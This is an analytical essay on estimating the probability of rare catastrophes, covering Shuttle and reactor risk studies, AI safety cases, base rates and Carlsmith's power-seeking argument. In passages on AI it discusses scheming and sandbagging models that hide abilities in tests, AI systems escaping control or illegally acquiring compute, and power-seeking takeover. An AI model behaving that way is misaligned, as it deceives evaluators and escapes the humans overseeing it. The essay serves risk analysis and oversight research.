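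The engineers were probably too optimistic as well, at least about the early flights. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used 30 years of experience to recalculate the risk at each stage of the programme, and found that it had hardly fallen over the first 25 flights. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) gives the recalculated risk for the first flight as 1 in 12. It estimates that even a detailed analysis just before the *Challenger* flight would have put the risk at about a fifth of its true value, because analysts didn't yet appreciate the dangers that destroyed the two Shuttles. These figures also come from a model, whose makers knew which accidents had happened.

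### Nuclear reactors

The *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975, also known as WASH-1400, was a much more careful attempt to calculate a small probability. Analysts had struggled with the problem for decades. *WASH-1400* (Bartel, 2016), a history of the study written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes a 1953 attempt at General Electric that failed partly because the staff couldn't imagine all the ways a reactor might fail. A later poll of experts put the chance of a major accident at around 1 in a million per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year). According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the officials who used this figure admitted that nobody would ever know the true one.

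The 1975 study used fault trees, diagrams that trace how failures of single parts could combine into an accident. It estimated the chance of a core melting at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. By 2014, the world's commercial reactors had run for about 15,000 reactor-years and had three such accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. Benjamin and colleagues calculate a rate of 1 in 5,000, four times the estimate. They count Fukushima once, and counting each of the three reactors that melted there would raise the rate to 1 in 3,000.

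This is weaker evidence against the study than it looks. If 1 in 20,000 were correct for every reactor, three or more accidents would still have had about a 4% chance. The study was also about American reactors, and Three Mile Island was the only one of the accidents in the United States. It came after some 400 reactor-years of American operation, over which the study's figure implied a 2% chance of a core melt. But little radioactivity escaped, and the *Evaluation of the Three Mile Island accident in the context of WASH-1400* found the accident consistent with the study's estimate for a release of that kind.

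The study expressed too much confidence. According to the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study*, a review led by the physicist Harold Lewis praised the study's method but called some calculations "indefensible" and criticised the "soothing tones" of the summary. The NRC disavowed the summary two months before the accident at Three Mile Island. The accident restored the study's reputation, because the study had identified small coolant leaks and operator mistakes as important causes of meltdowns. Some of its defenders were overconfident too. Five years before Chernobyl, *WASH-1400* (1981), an article in the journal *Nuclear Technology*, concluded that the study's core-melt probability could not be an underestimate.

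Benjamin and colleagues suggest a margin for such surprises based on these and other records. They would add about four times the known risk for a new technology that a hierarchical organisation develops under significant time pressure, with cost or schedule mattering at least as much as safety, and up to nine times the known risk if the pressure is extreme. They would add nothing for a system that has flown or run at least 125 times and whose failure rate has levelled off. Delta rockets, whose makers had replaced unreliable parts of an earlier rocket, had almost no unknown risks at the start.

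This margin multiplies the estimate by at most ten, whereas Ord and colleagues' example multiplies it by a thousand. The records can't show which is right for an estimate of 1 in a billion, because they come from systems that fail often enough for people to count the failures. But they show that careful analyses of new machines have been too low by a factor of about four or five, and that managers with a schedule to keep can be wrong by a factor of more than a thousand. For many low estimates, the chance that the reasoning is wrong is therefore higher than 1 in 1,000.

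### Confidence in AI safety cases

AI developers have begun writing safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants and aircraft. An AI safety case might conclude that a model can't give attackers significant help, but a decision-maker also needs to know how likely the argument is to be sound.

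Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to calculate how likely the reasoning was to be wrong in part of a safety case about cyberattacks. The developer would claim that it could detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. To do so, it had to detect the attack within one day, revise the safety case within five more and shut the model down within another one. These claims and the assumptions linking them to the evidence made up the seven parts of the argument.

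If the parts are independent and all of them are necessary, the confidence in the whole is the product of the confidence in each. To be 95% confident in the whole, the developer would have to be about 99.3% confident in every part:

0.993 × 0.993 × 0.993 × 0.993 × 0.993 × 0.993 × 0.993 ≈ 0.95

Barrett, Fox and colleagues doubt that developers can reach 99.3% confidence in claims about future events, and a full safety case would have many more parts. Oddly, the method also gives a developer a lower score for spelling out more of its assumptions than for leaving them unstated. Confidence could be higher if separate arguments supported the same claim, as they did for the LHC, but Barrett, Fox and colleagues leave open whether anyone can reach the confidence that catastrophic risks require.

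Even a 95% chance that the safety case is sound may not be enough in the release example. Suppose the safety case puts the probability of the accident at 1 in a million, but has a 5% chance of being unsound. If it is unsound, the developer would go back to its estimate of 1 in 1,000. The corrected probability is then about 1 in 20,000, and the developer should buy the safety programme. Almost all of the remaining risk comes from the possible flaw, so lowering the safety case's estimate to 1 in 10 million would change the corrected probability very little. The developer would do better to look for mistakes in the safety case.

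Google DeepMind published a safety case for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in 2025. The company argued that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both some awareness of its own situation and the stealth of the most skilled humans, and that tests showed Gemini lacked these abilities. Six outside reviewers then spent a total of about four months of working time looking for mistakes in the argument. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) report in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* that the tests moderately supported the claim that the model did poorly on the tested tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities that would matter in use. The company hadn't assessed its own confidence in the conclusion.

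The reviewers also challenged what Ord and colleagues would call the theory, in this case Google DeepMind's assumption that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm unless they are exceptionally stealthy. The reviewers replied that a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers in 2024, and that a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012. CrowdStrike is a good example, but the crash was an accident and doesn't show that an AI system could cause such damage on purpose. The Knight Capital loss was below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm.

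This suggests that 1 in 1,000 would be far too low an estimate of the chance that an AI safety case is flawed. It doesn't show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous, just as the flaw in the RHIC study didn't show that the collider was. The reviewers declined to give a probability of their own, because the necessary judgements were too subjective and the tests overlapped. They also couldn't tell whether the company had used the safety case to decide whether to release the model or had written it only as research.

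Some safety engineers think that AI developers have copied the form of a safety case without the work that makes it reliable. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out that aircraft makers base their safety claims on design decisions made over years to reduce particular dangers, not merely on the absence of crashes in tests. AI safety cases tend to focus on tests of a finished model, and Feakins and colleagues warn that these cases could become "paper safety", documents that approve a decision already made.

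Ord and colleagues recommend that one team estimate a risk, another try to show that the danger is real, and each criticise the other's work. Barrett, Fox and colleagues propose something similar for AI and cite an outside review of a missile defence system that found a risk of accidental launch. Such reviewers are useful partly because they have no wish to confirm that the system is safe.

Flaws in a safety case may be harder to notice when an AI model writes it. A good safety case used to be evidence that the people who wrote it understood the system, but an AI model can now produce a coherent one that nobody at the company understands. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes that the person who approves a release should have to show that they can explain the safety argument, challenge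 it and predict what would follow if part of it failed. The researchers devised tests of this ability but haven't yet tried them on real decision-makers.

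## What past frequencies can say about an event that has not happened

A developer that distrusts its own safety case could look at the accident record instead. No AI system has killed a million people, and each year without such an accident is some evidence that the risk is low, but the record is too short to show that the risk is very low.

### Zero accidents

Doctors who try a new treatment on a few patients have the same problem. If none of them has a bad reaction, the treatment may be harmless or the patients may have been lucky. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, give a formula for the highest rate of harm that such a result leaves open. After n trials without an event, at 95% confidence, it is

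upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is close to 3/n when n is large. If the true rate were above this bound, a clean record would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring.

The bound is an upper limit, so using it as an estimate can overstate the real frequency. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that this can happen when drug regulators use 3/n as the frequency of a side effect that nobody in a trial had. One way to get an estimate is Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the chance of an event at the next trial, after n trials without one, at 1/(n + 2).

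| Years without a catastrophe | Upper bound on the yearly risk | Laplace's estimate for the next year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 8.3% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.10% |
| 30,000 | 0.010% | 0.003% |

Showing from the record alone that the risk is below 1 in 10,000 a year would therefore take about 30,000 years without a catastrophe. Laplace's rule isn't much help with a short record either. After ten years without a catastrophe, it implies a 48% chance of at least one in the next ten. The rule starts by treating every yearly risk from 0 to 100% as equally likely, and ten years of evidence aren't enough to outweigh that assumption.

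The developer in the release example could count releases instead of years. About 300 releases without a catastrophe would rule out a risk of 1 in 100 per release, the top of the plausible range. But this works only if the next model is like the earlier ones, and developers usually release a new model because it can do more than the last one.

Even decades of survival may provide little evidence about which forecast of extinction was more accurate. *The Extinction Tournament*, an essay about the XPT, asks who will have been right if humanity reaches 2100, the people who gave AI a 3% chance of causing extinction or those who gave it 0.4%. The first group gave survival a 97% chance and the second gave it 99.6%, so survival would favour the second group's forecast by a factor of only 1.03.

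### Humanity's own survival

The longest clean record is that of our own species, which has existed for at least 200,000 years. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used it to limit the yearly risk of extinction from all natural causes together, including any that nobody has identified. If the risk is a constant μ per year, the chance of surviving for t years is

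P(survival) = e^(−μt)

If the risk of extinction were 1 in 14,000 a year, humanity would have had only about a one in a million chance of lasting this long, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance would have been 10%, so the true risk is probably lower than 1 in 87,000 too. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, lowers that second bound to 1 in 870,000.

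These limits apply only to dangers that have stayed the same or diminished. Our ancestors survived 200,000 years of volcanoes and asteroids, but they never faced nuclear weapons or advanced AI, so their survival is no reason to think that the risk from AI is low. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point out that President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even. If a nuclear war had a one in a thousand chance of ending humanity, the risk in 1962 was more than four times the limit of 1 in 14,000.

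Survivors are also a biased sample, as Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out in the debate about particle colliders. Any species that studies its own history will find that it survived, however dangerous its past was. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) discuss this gap in the record as an "anthropic shadow" in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how far this bias could distort their result. In their simplest model, allowing for it raised the limits by less than a factor of two. If extinction were very likely, the few species that survived long enough to do science would mostly be those that developed it quickly, so they would look back on a short history. Humans have a long history, which suggests that extinction was not that likely.

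The argument fails if science always takes around 200,000 years to appear, because every surviving species would then have a long history. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible, partly because some African communities were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread elsewhere. The bias matters much less for smaller catastrophes, because many people would survive to record an accident that killed a million.

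### Why asteroids are easier

Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids before one hits by extrapolating from small impacts, which Narayanan and Kapoor mention on AI as Normal Technology. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues collected estimates that asteroids at least 1 km across hit Earth about once every 500,000 years, and those at least 5 km across about once every six million years.

Counting the asteroids that pass close to the Earth also improves estimates of the risk of a strike. Beard and colleagues take an example from the risk analyst Gordon Woo, in which asteroids of a certain size have a 0.4% chance of striking the Earth each year. There is a 67% chance that a century will pass without a strike, and if it does, an analyst who counted only strikes would underestimate the risk.

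Estimates can differ widely even when they are based on physical records. Published estimates of how often a volcano ejects more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material range from once in 17,000 years to once in 1.1 million years. The differences can be far larger when human behaviour is involved. Beard and colleagues cite two estimates, both from the same simple model, of the chance that laboratory research on influenza would cause a pandemic. The estimates differed by a factor of more than ten million.

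*Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* similarly extrapolates from human disasters. Since 1500, 11 events have each killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade, or about one every 50 years. Events that killed 10% were about a tenth as common. If this pattern continued to 100%, the chance of extinction would be 1 in 5,000 a year, nearly three times the upper limit that humanity's survival almost certainly places on the risk from natural causes. The pattern also fails for smaller events, since those that killed 0.1% were less than half as common as it predicts. So five centuries of records are a poor basis for estimating the chance of the largest disasters, and AI has a much shorter record.

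### Choosing cases to compare with AI

Narayanan and Kapoor hold that extinction caused by AI has no usable reference class. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, a self-described rough exercise, collected several anyway and used them to estimate the risk over the first fifty years of superhuman AI:

| Reference class | What the percentages measure | Lowest | Highest | Weighted average |
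|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged extinction threats, such as asteroids and bioterrorism | Chance of human extinction | 0 | 0.056% | 0.005% |
| AI systems so far | Chance of killing eight billion people | 0 | 0.10% | 0.07% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | Almost 0 | 58.5% | 2.3% |
| Threatening inventions | Chance of human extinction | 0.61% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Species facing a much more capable newcomer | Share that die out | 0 | 67% | 6.7% |

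The averages depend on the method as well as the cases. For displaced species, a geometric mean gives 0.5% instead of 6.7%.

Industrial accidents have the causes most similar to those in the release example. A company under commercial pressure operates a complicated system, and its safeguards fail. But an explosion at a chemical plant does most of its damage nearby, whereas copies of an AI model run in many places and could all fail in the same way. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* found that technological disasters had killed far fewer people than wars, famines and epidemics. Industrial accidents are therefore a reason to expect some kind of failure, but they lower the estimated probability of one that kills a million people.

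AI is also clearly one of the inventions that people have found threatening, none of which has caused extinction. This record lowers the estimate only slightly because there are so few cases. Freitas-Groff's lowest figure, 0.61%, corresponds to about 81 inventions without an extinction. Laplace's rule would give about twice that, 1.2%, for the same 81 because it starts from a different assumption. The comparison leaves out people's main worry about AI, which is that it might pursue its own goals.

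The extinction rates of displaced species raise the estimate most. Between about 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, as humans spread around the world, about a third of mammals died out, compared with around 4% at the normal rate. *Vertebrates on the brink as indicators of biological annihilation* calculates that if the vertebrates now closest to extinction disappear by 2050, the world will have lost 1,058 species since 1900, instead of the nine expected at the normal rate. That is 117 times the normal rate, but less than 4% of the 29,400 species studied.

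Someone who wanted a higher figure could narrow the class to other human species, all of which are extinct, some probably because of our ancestors. AI resembles early humans in that it is a more capable newcomer that might compete for resources. But people design and test AI and decide whether to release it, and the species that died out had no such control over early humans.

Recorded AI incidents are useful evidence because they involve real AI systems, and they lower the estimate because the harm so far has been limited. But future systems may be far more capable, and using these records means extrapolating from small harms to enormous ones. Suppose there were 100 fatal AI incidents a year. The chance of one that kills a million people would be about 1 in 10,000 a year if incidents become ten times rarer with each tenfold rise in deaths, but 1 in 10 billion if they become a hundred times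 rarer. Freitas-Groff calls the fit of such distributions tenuous.

Failed predictions of doom also lower the estimate, because they came from people who, like those now warning about AI, thought the world might be about to end. But their mistakes are evidence about how people make predictions, not about AI. For extinction, the record can contain only failures, because nobody would be left to record a correct prediction. Even after 100 failures, the upper bound on the chance that the next prediction is right would be 3%. The list of failed predictions is also shorter if it includes only those about technology. According to Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), the early Industrial Revolution, from about the 1770s, produced no fears of a technological apocalypse.

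The astronomer Carl Sagan, whom Beard and colleagues quote, thought apocalyptic predictions needed stronger evidence than others because the stakes were higher. Price's "big bang, low bar" seems to be the opposite view, that higher stakes reduce the evidence needed. The two are compatible if Sagan's standard applies to believing a prediction and Price's to investigating it.

### Quiet years, near misses and tests

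*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* argues that another year without a catastrophe barely helps people decide which theory of AI risk is correct, because theories of disaster and theories of safety can both predict that none would have happened yet. The essay calls this problem "evidential screening". Estimates of asteroid risk, by contrast, converge because everyone has to fit their theory to the same observations of orbits.

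How much a year without a catastrophe should reassure us depends on when the danger begins. Suppose that in a dangerous world, AI is harmless until it reaches a certain level of ability, and then has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe each year. In a safe world, the chance is always close to zero. Quiet years before AI reaches that level are no evidence of which world we are in. After that, seven quiet years cut the odds that the world is dangerous to about half, and 22 cut them to about a tenth. But nobody knows whether AI has reached that level, so we can't tell which years to count.

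Near misses could be more informative because they should happen more often than catastrophes. Suppose a serious near miss, in which an AI system escapes control and somebody stops it in time, has a 50% chance each year in the dangerous world and a 5% chance in the safe one. A year with a near miss would multiply the odds that we are in the dangerous world by ten. Five years without one would divide those odds by about 25, as long as companies reported every near miss.

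People would also have to agree beforehand on what a near miss means. NASA officials treated the erosion of the Space Shuttle's O-rings as evidence of a safety margin, and an AI system's failed escape might likewise convince some people that containment works. The essay gives the example of an AI system illegally acquiring $100 million of computing resources as a warning sign that rival camps could agree on.

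Model evaluations can provide evidence of danger before an accident happens. If a dangerous model would fail a test 80% of the time and a safe model 10%, a failure multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by 8, and a pass divides them by 4.5. However, a second pass may add little evidence, because a model that hid its abilities in one test could hide them in the next. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) points out that tests also depend on the testers' imagination.

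Near misses and tests could in principle distinguish a safe world from a dangerous one, but only if people know roughly how often each result would occur in each world. The forecasters in the 2023 follow-up study looked hard for such signals and found none that they expected to bring the two sides much closer to agreement by 2030.

### Events nobody has listed

Analysts can estimate a probability only for an event someone has described. Carpenter and colleagues sort catastrophes into those that have happened, those people have imagined, and those nobody has imagined. They warn against what Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the tendency to assume that the worst past event is the worst that can happen.

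In American terrorism insurance, a federal programme partly addresses this problem by requiring insurers to estimate their losses from attacks that have never occurred. One scenario describes a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta, and specifies the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind speed.

Carpenter and colleagues propose a similar process for AI. One team would write detailed scenarios, and a separate group of insurance underwriters would estimate how likely each was and how much damage it would do. An agency would publish the results and commission the next scenario. Because the underwriters wouldn't have written the scenarios, they could more easily dismiss a frightening one as far-fetched.

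The paper calculates what an analyst would miss by staying out of this process. If the underwriters expect a scenario to happen λ times a year with an average loss of ξ, and the analyst would have thought of it anyway with probability π, the analyst's expected error is

error = (π − 1) × λ × ξ

If a scenario has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year and would cause a loss of $10 billion, its expected loss is $10 million a year. An analyst with a 20% chance of thinking of the scenario will underestimate the expected loss by $8 million a year on average.

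The analyst's error here is measured against the underwriters' estimate rather than the true risk, so the formula can't show that the underwriters are right. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that there is no "reality check" without a real catastrophe. Most of the terrorism scenarios are also local attacks, which are easier to price than an AI accident that kills a million people. The people who write scenarios may prefer dramatic ones, and a misaligned AI system might deliberately do something that nobody had imagined.

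The main benefit for the developer would be finding pathways that it had left out of its estimate of 1 in 10,000. Some pathways would remain undiscovered, and the process can't show how much risk they add.

### Starting from a base rate

Critics call the choice of comparisons "reference-class tennis" because each side can keep answering with a case that suits it. Freitas-Groff replies that some comparisons are more plausible than others, and that listing them shows which ones someone must rely on to defend a high or low estimate. Someone who gives heavy weight to what humans did to other animals should be more worried than someone who looks mainly at past inventions.

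A base rate is most useful as a starting point, because anyone who departs from it has to explain why. Suppose the developer counts 500 earlier releases of AI models, none of which killed a million people. Laplace's rule gives a chance of 1 in 502 that the next one will. The developer needs reasons to lower this by a factor of 20 to defend its best guess of 1 in 10,000, and by a factor of 50 to justify skipping the safety programme. It could argue that Laplace's starting assumption is much too pessimistic, or that several safeguards would have to fail together. An adviser who thinks the risk is higher than 1 in 502 also needs a reason, such as an ability that none of the earlier models had.

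*Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* applies base rates to the risk from AI. People have invented many technologies, and none has caused a catastrophe that killed 1% of humanity, so the novelty of AI isn't enough to justify a high estimate. The events that did kill that many people were epidemics, famines and wars. Germs copy themselves, and armies coordinate to seek power. AI systems can also copy themselves, and developers can train them to coordinate. These similarities are a reason to put the risk from AI above the base rate for inventions, but they don't show how far above.

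## How many steps lie between the evidence and the estimate

When forecasters can't estimate the probability of a catastrophe from past disasters, they often multiply the probabilities of the steps that would lead to it, as in Tokson's three-part method. The inference distance between the evidence and the estimate grows with the number of steps and the uncertainty about each one.

### Six premises about power-seeking AI

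Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, broke one story of AI catastrophe into six premises. In this story, people build AI systems that seek power because power helps the systems pursue their goals, and humans fail to stop them. Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Product so far |
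|---|---|---|
| People can build, at a reasonable cost, highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand how to gain power | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Building systems that don't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
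| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith defines an existential catastrophe as a drastic loss of humanity's long-term potential, whether or not people die out. Multiplying his probabilities for the premises gives about 5%, and he would have added a percentage point or two for cases of power-seeking that don't fit the premises. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%. His note on the change gives no new figures for the premises, so readers can't tell which ones he had reconsidered.

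For the first premise, Carlsmith could draw on his colleagues' research into the pace of AI progress, but the others rest mostly on argument. He thought the third might well be true because developers select AI systems for how they behave in training, without directly controlling or understanding the systems' goals. He still gave it only 40%, partly because he expected tests to reveal many problems before release. On the fifth, he pointed out that $1 trillion is about the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, far short of the defeat of humanity. Someone else could accept all these sensible considerations and still choose quite different numbers. When Carlsmith tried low and high figures for the premises, the product ranged from about 0.1% to 40%.

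Events can settle some premises in a chain like this, which leaves fewer uncertain steps. If someone now considers the first two premises certain, the probability of each becomes 100%, and Carlsmith's original 5% estimate rises to about 10% with the other four probabilities unchanged.

### From a laboratory test to expected deaths

AI developers test whether their models have knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, tried to work out what such tests imply about deaths from an epidemic started by one person or a very small group. Reduced to its main links, the chain has data at one end and very little at the other:

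| Link | What is known about it |
|---|---|
| The AI model has dangerous knowledge | Measured, by comparing models with experts on tests |
| The model helps people who lack expertise | Partly measured, in trials with volunteers |
| Somebody attempts an attack | A few past cases, and judgement |
| The attempt succeeds | Past cases, comparisons with other fields, and judgement |
| The disease spreads | Mostly judgement |
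| People die | Mostly judgement, with tolls from 100,000 to 10 million considered plausible |

Even the step from a model's knowledge to practical help has surprised forecasters. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered written questions and did computer-based tasks in biology, and those with AI were about four times as accurate as those without. But in the eight-week trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks, some with AI and the internet and others with the internet alone. Only 5.2% of the AI group completed all three core tasks, against 6.6% of the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that forecasters had expected 27% of the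 AI group and 12% of the others to succeed.

Across all the tasks, the trial's best estimate was a 1.4-fold improvement with AI, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.6, so the trial doesn't rule out that AI helped. The result applies only to novices using the AI models of mid-2025.

Righetti combined the links to estimate the effect of a hypothetical AI model that substantially improved would-be attackers' laboratory skills and planning, with no new safeguards in place. The yearly chance of an epidemic rose from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. But the 90% range for the 14,000 estimate ran from 1,200 to 305,000, about a 250-fold span. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the work and gave their own estimates. Their median was 8,000 deaths a year, with an even wider range.

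### How error grows along a chain

Suppose a forecaster multiplies five estimates, each of which is typically wrong by a factor of three in one direction or the other. In the worst case, all five errors point the same way and the product is wrong by a factor of 3⁵, or 243. If the errors are independent, this is unlikely, because some estimates will be too high and others too low. The typical error then grows with the square root of the number of links:

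typical error = 3^√5 ≈ 12

More generally, n independent links that are each uncertain by a factor of k give a typical error of a factor of k^√n. If the developer's estimate of 1 in 10,000 in the release example came from a chain of five links, each uncertain by a factor of 3, a typical error in either direction would put the true probability at about 1 in 117,000 or 1 in 860. The break-even probability for the safety programme, 1 in 25,000, lies between these two values.

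Multiplying best guesses also underestimates the expected loss, which depends on the mean probability. If each guess is the median of a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the mean of this five-link product is about 20 times the product of the guesses, which would raise the developer's estimate from 1 in 10,000 to roughly 1 in 500.

The twelvefold figure assumes that the errors in different links are independent. Jackson and colleagues point out that most current models of AI risk assume independence and few justify it. Five links have ten pairs that might be related, and ten links have 45. AI abilities tend to improve together, so someone who underestimates how much AI helps with one step of an attack has probably underestimated its help with other steps too. If every pair of errors had a correlation of 0.5, the typical error for five links would be about 70-fold.

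Errors in Carlsmith's chain are somewhat different because its probabilities are high. An estimate of 40% for a premise can't be too low by more than a factor of 2.5, because no probability exceeds 100%, though it could be too high by any factor. Errors of a factor of three or more in both directions are more likely for a quantity like the number of people who would attempt an attack, which has no upper limit close to the estimate.

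### Do long chains give answers that are too low?

Yudkowsky thinks that breaking a prediction into many stages can make it look much less likely than it is, and calls this the "multiple stage fallacy". Carlsmith listed several ways this could affect his own estimate.

People are reluctant to call anything almost certain, so each extra premise tends to lower the combined probability. Ten premises rated at 90% each multiply to 35%, even if each is really close to 100%. People also find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises have turned out true when they judge a later one. Suppose four steps each seem 50% likely on their own, but each would be 80% likely once the one before it had happened. Someone who treats the steps as independent gets 6%, when the right answer is 26%.

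A chain also leaves out other routes to the same disaster. A laboratory might build a power-seeking system out of scientific curiosity, with no strong incentive to do so. Carlsmith's second premise would then be false, but the catastrophe could still happen. He therefore regards the product of his probabilities as a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI.

But a forecaster who skips the steps can make the opposite mistake. A vivid story of an AI takeover can seem likely because each event follows naturally from the last, and the listener never counts how many of them must happen. Carlsmith's own account struck him as "a very specific way things could go", and he suspected that such visions of the future are generally wrong. He also noted that some outcomes require many things to happen, and that an argument with fewer premises may just leave them unstated.

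As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises, assigned them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is weak evidence that the number of premises didn't matter, because by then he was used to thinking in terms of the longer version.

The estimate can depend heavily on which outcome the forecaster describes as a chain of required steps. If catastrophe requires six things to happen, each with an 80% chance, its probability is 26%. If avoiding catastrophe requires six such things, perhaps because several companies and governments must all act carefully, the probability of catastrophe is 74%. A forecaster could write out both chains and check whether the probabilities of catastrophe and safety add up to 100%. If they don't, at least one of the chains is wrong.

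### Combining many people's answers

In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay written for a prize competition, Bates argued that people who multiply single best guesses overestimate the risk. Bates asked 42 people interested in AI risk to estimate the probabilities of steps adapted from Carlsmith's. The questions assumed that artificial general intelligence already existed and excluded catastrophes that people deliberately cause with AI. Multiplying the average answers gave an 18.7% chance of catastrophe.

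Bates then had a computer pick one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiply the answers, and repeat this 5,000 times. Slightly more than half of the products were below 3%, while about 5% were 50% or higher. One low answer makes a product small, and high answers can't offset it because multiplying by even 100% doesn't raise the product. For example, four answers of 60% and one of 10% give 1.3%. Bates summarised the 5,000 results as a risk of about 1.6%.

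Readers objected to how Bates had combined the results. The 1.6% is a geometric mean of odds, which gives very low results much more influence than an ordinary average does. For example, if a risk is equally likely to be 1% or 49%, the right probability for a fair bet is 25%, but the geometric mean of the odds corresponds to about 9%. One reader put the ordinary average of Bates's simulations at 9.65%. The simulations also conflict with using 1.6% as a probability to act on, because a 5% chance that the risk is at least 50% contributes at least 2.5% by itself.

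Bates replied that there are good reasons to use a geometric mean to pool different people's forecasts, and that the spread of results matters more than any average. Both points are reasonable, but neither makes 1.6% the right figure for an expected loss. The wide spread does support Bates's practical advice to spend more on finding out whether the risk is high or low.

Bates acknowledged another problem with mixing answers at random. If people who expect AI to be easy to align also expect it to be easy to contain, combining one person's answer on alignment with another's on containment produces chains of estimates that no respondent believes. Respondents who forgot to assume that the earlier steps had happened would also have lowered the results.

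Bates also asked respondents for the overall probability directly, which allows a rough test of whether chains lower estimates. The average direct answer was 23.2%, against 18.7% from the steps. Among the 14 respondents who considered themselves experts, the figures were 39.1% and 29.6%. Breaking the question into steps lowered the estimate by about a fifth to a quarter, which is small compared with the disagreement about AI risk in general.

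The separate steps also showed where the experts differed from the rest, which a single overall probability wouldn't have done. The two groups gave similar answers to most questions, but the experts put the chance that a misbehaving AI would go on to disempower humanity at 76%, compared with 57% for all respondents.

### What recent models measure and what they leave to experts

In 2025, Wisakanto and colleagues adapted probabilistic risk assessment, the method behind the *Reactor Safety Study*, to AI. As Jackson and colleagues describe it, assessors work forwards from what an AI system can do and backwards from possible harms to society, looking for paths that connect the two. They place each risk in a band instead of calculating one probability, and write down their assumptions. The method should make them less likely to overlook a path, but it doesn't measure the links, so they still have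 to judge how likely and severe each harm would be.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out a more numerical approach to misuse risk. Researchers estimate the number of attackers, how often each attacks, the chance of success and the damage, first without AI and then with it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies this method to nine kinds of cyberattack. The estimated risk was higher with AI in seven, and all four factors contributed to the increase.

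The only measured input to these cyber models was AI systems' performance on two sets of security tasks. Experts then guessed how a given score would change each of the four factors, and some of these experts were simulated by AI models. Simulated experts are cheap and plentiful, but using AI systems to estimate the danger from AI systems is circular. The researchers advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers.

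In biology, the gap between measurement and judgement is wider. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) defines the risk from attacks as

risk = number of attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

but gives no values for attempts or harm in the biological case. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked people to estimate the whole chain at once. They surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading forecasters about the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, whether by accident or on purpose.

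The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study. Most participants didn't expect AI to reach that level until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already reached it when the researchers had it tested in April 2025. The fivefold increase in risk is still the experts' guess, because the test measured only the model's performance at troubleshooting.

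A later survey suggests that this guess was unreliable. After AI had matched the virologists, Parry and colleagues asked 77 experts and superforecasters about a similar outbreak in 2028, and their median estimate was again 0.3%, not 1.5%. The two surveys had different respondents, so this doesn't prove that anybody was inconsistent. But people may not react to an actual test result as others predicted when it was hypothetical.

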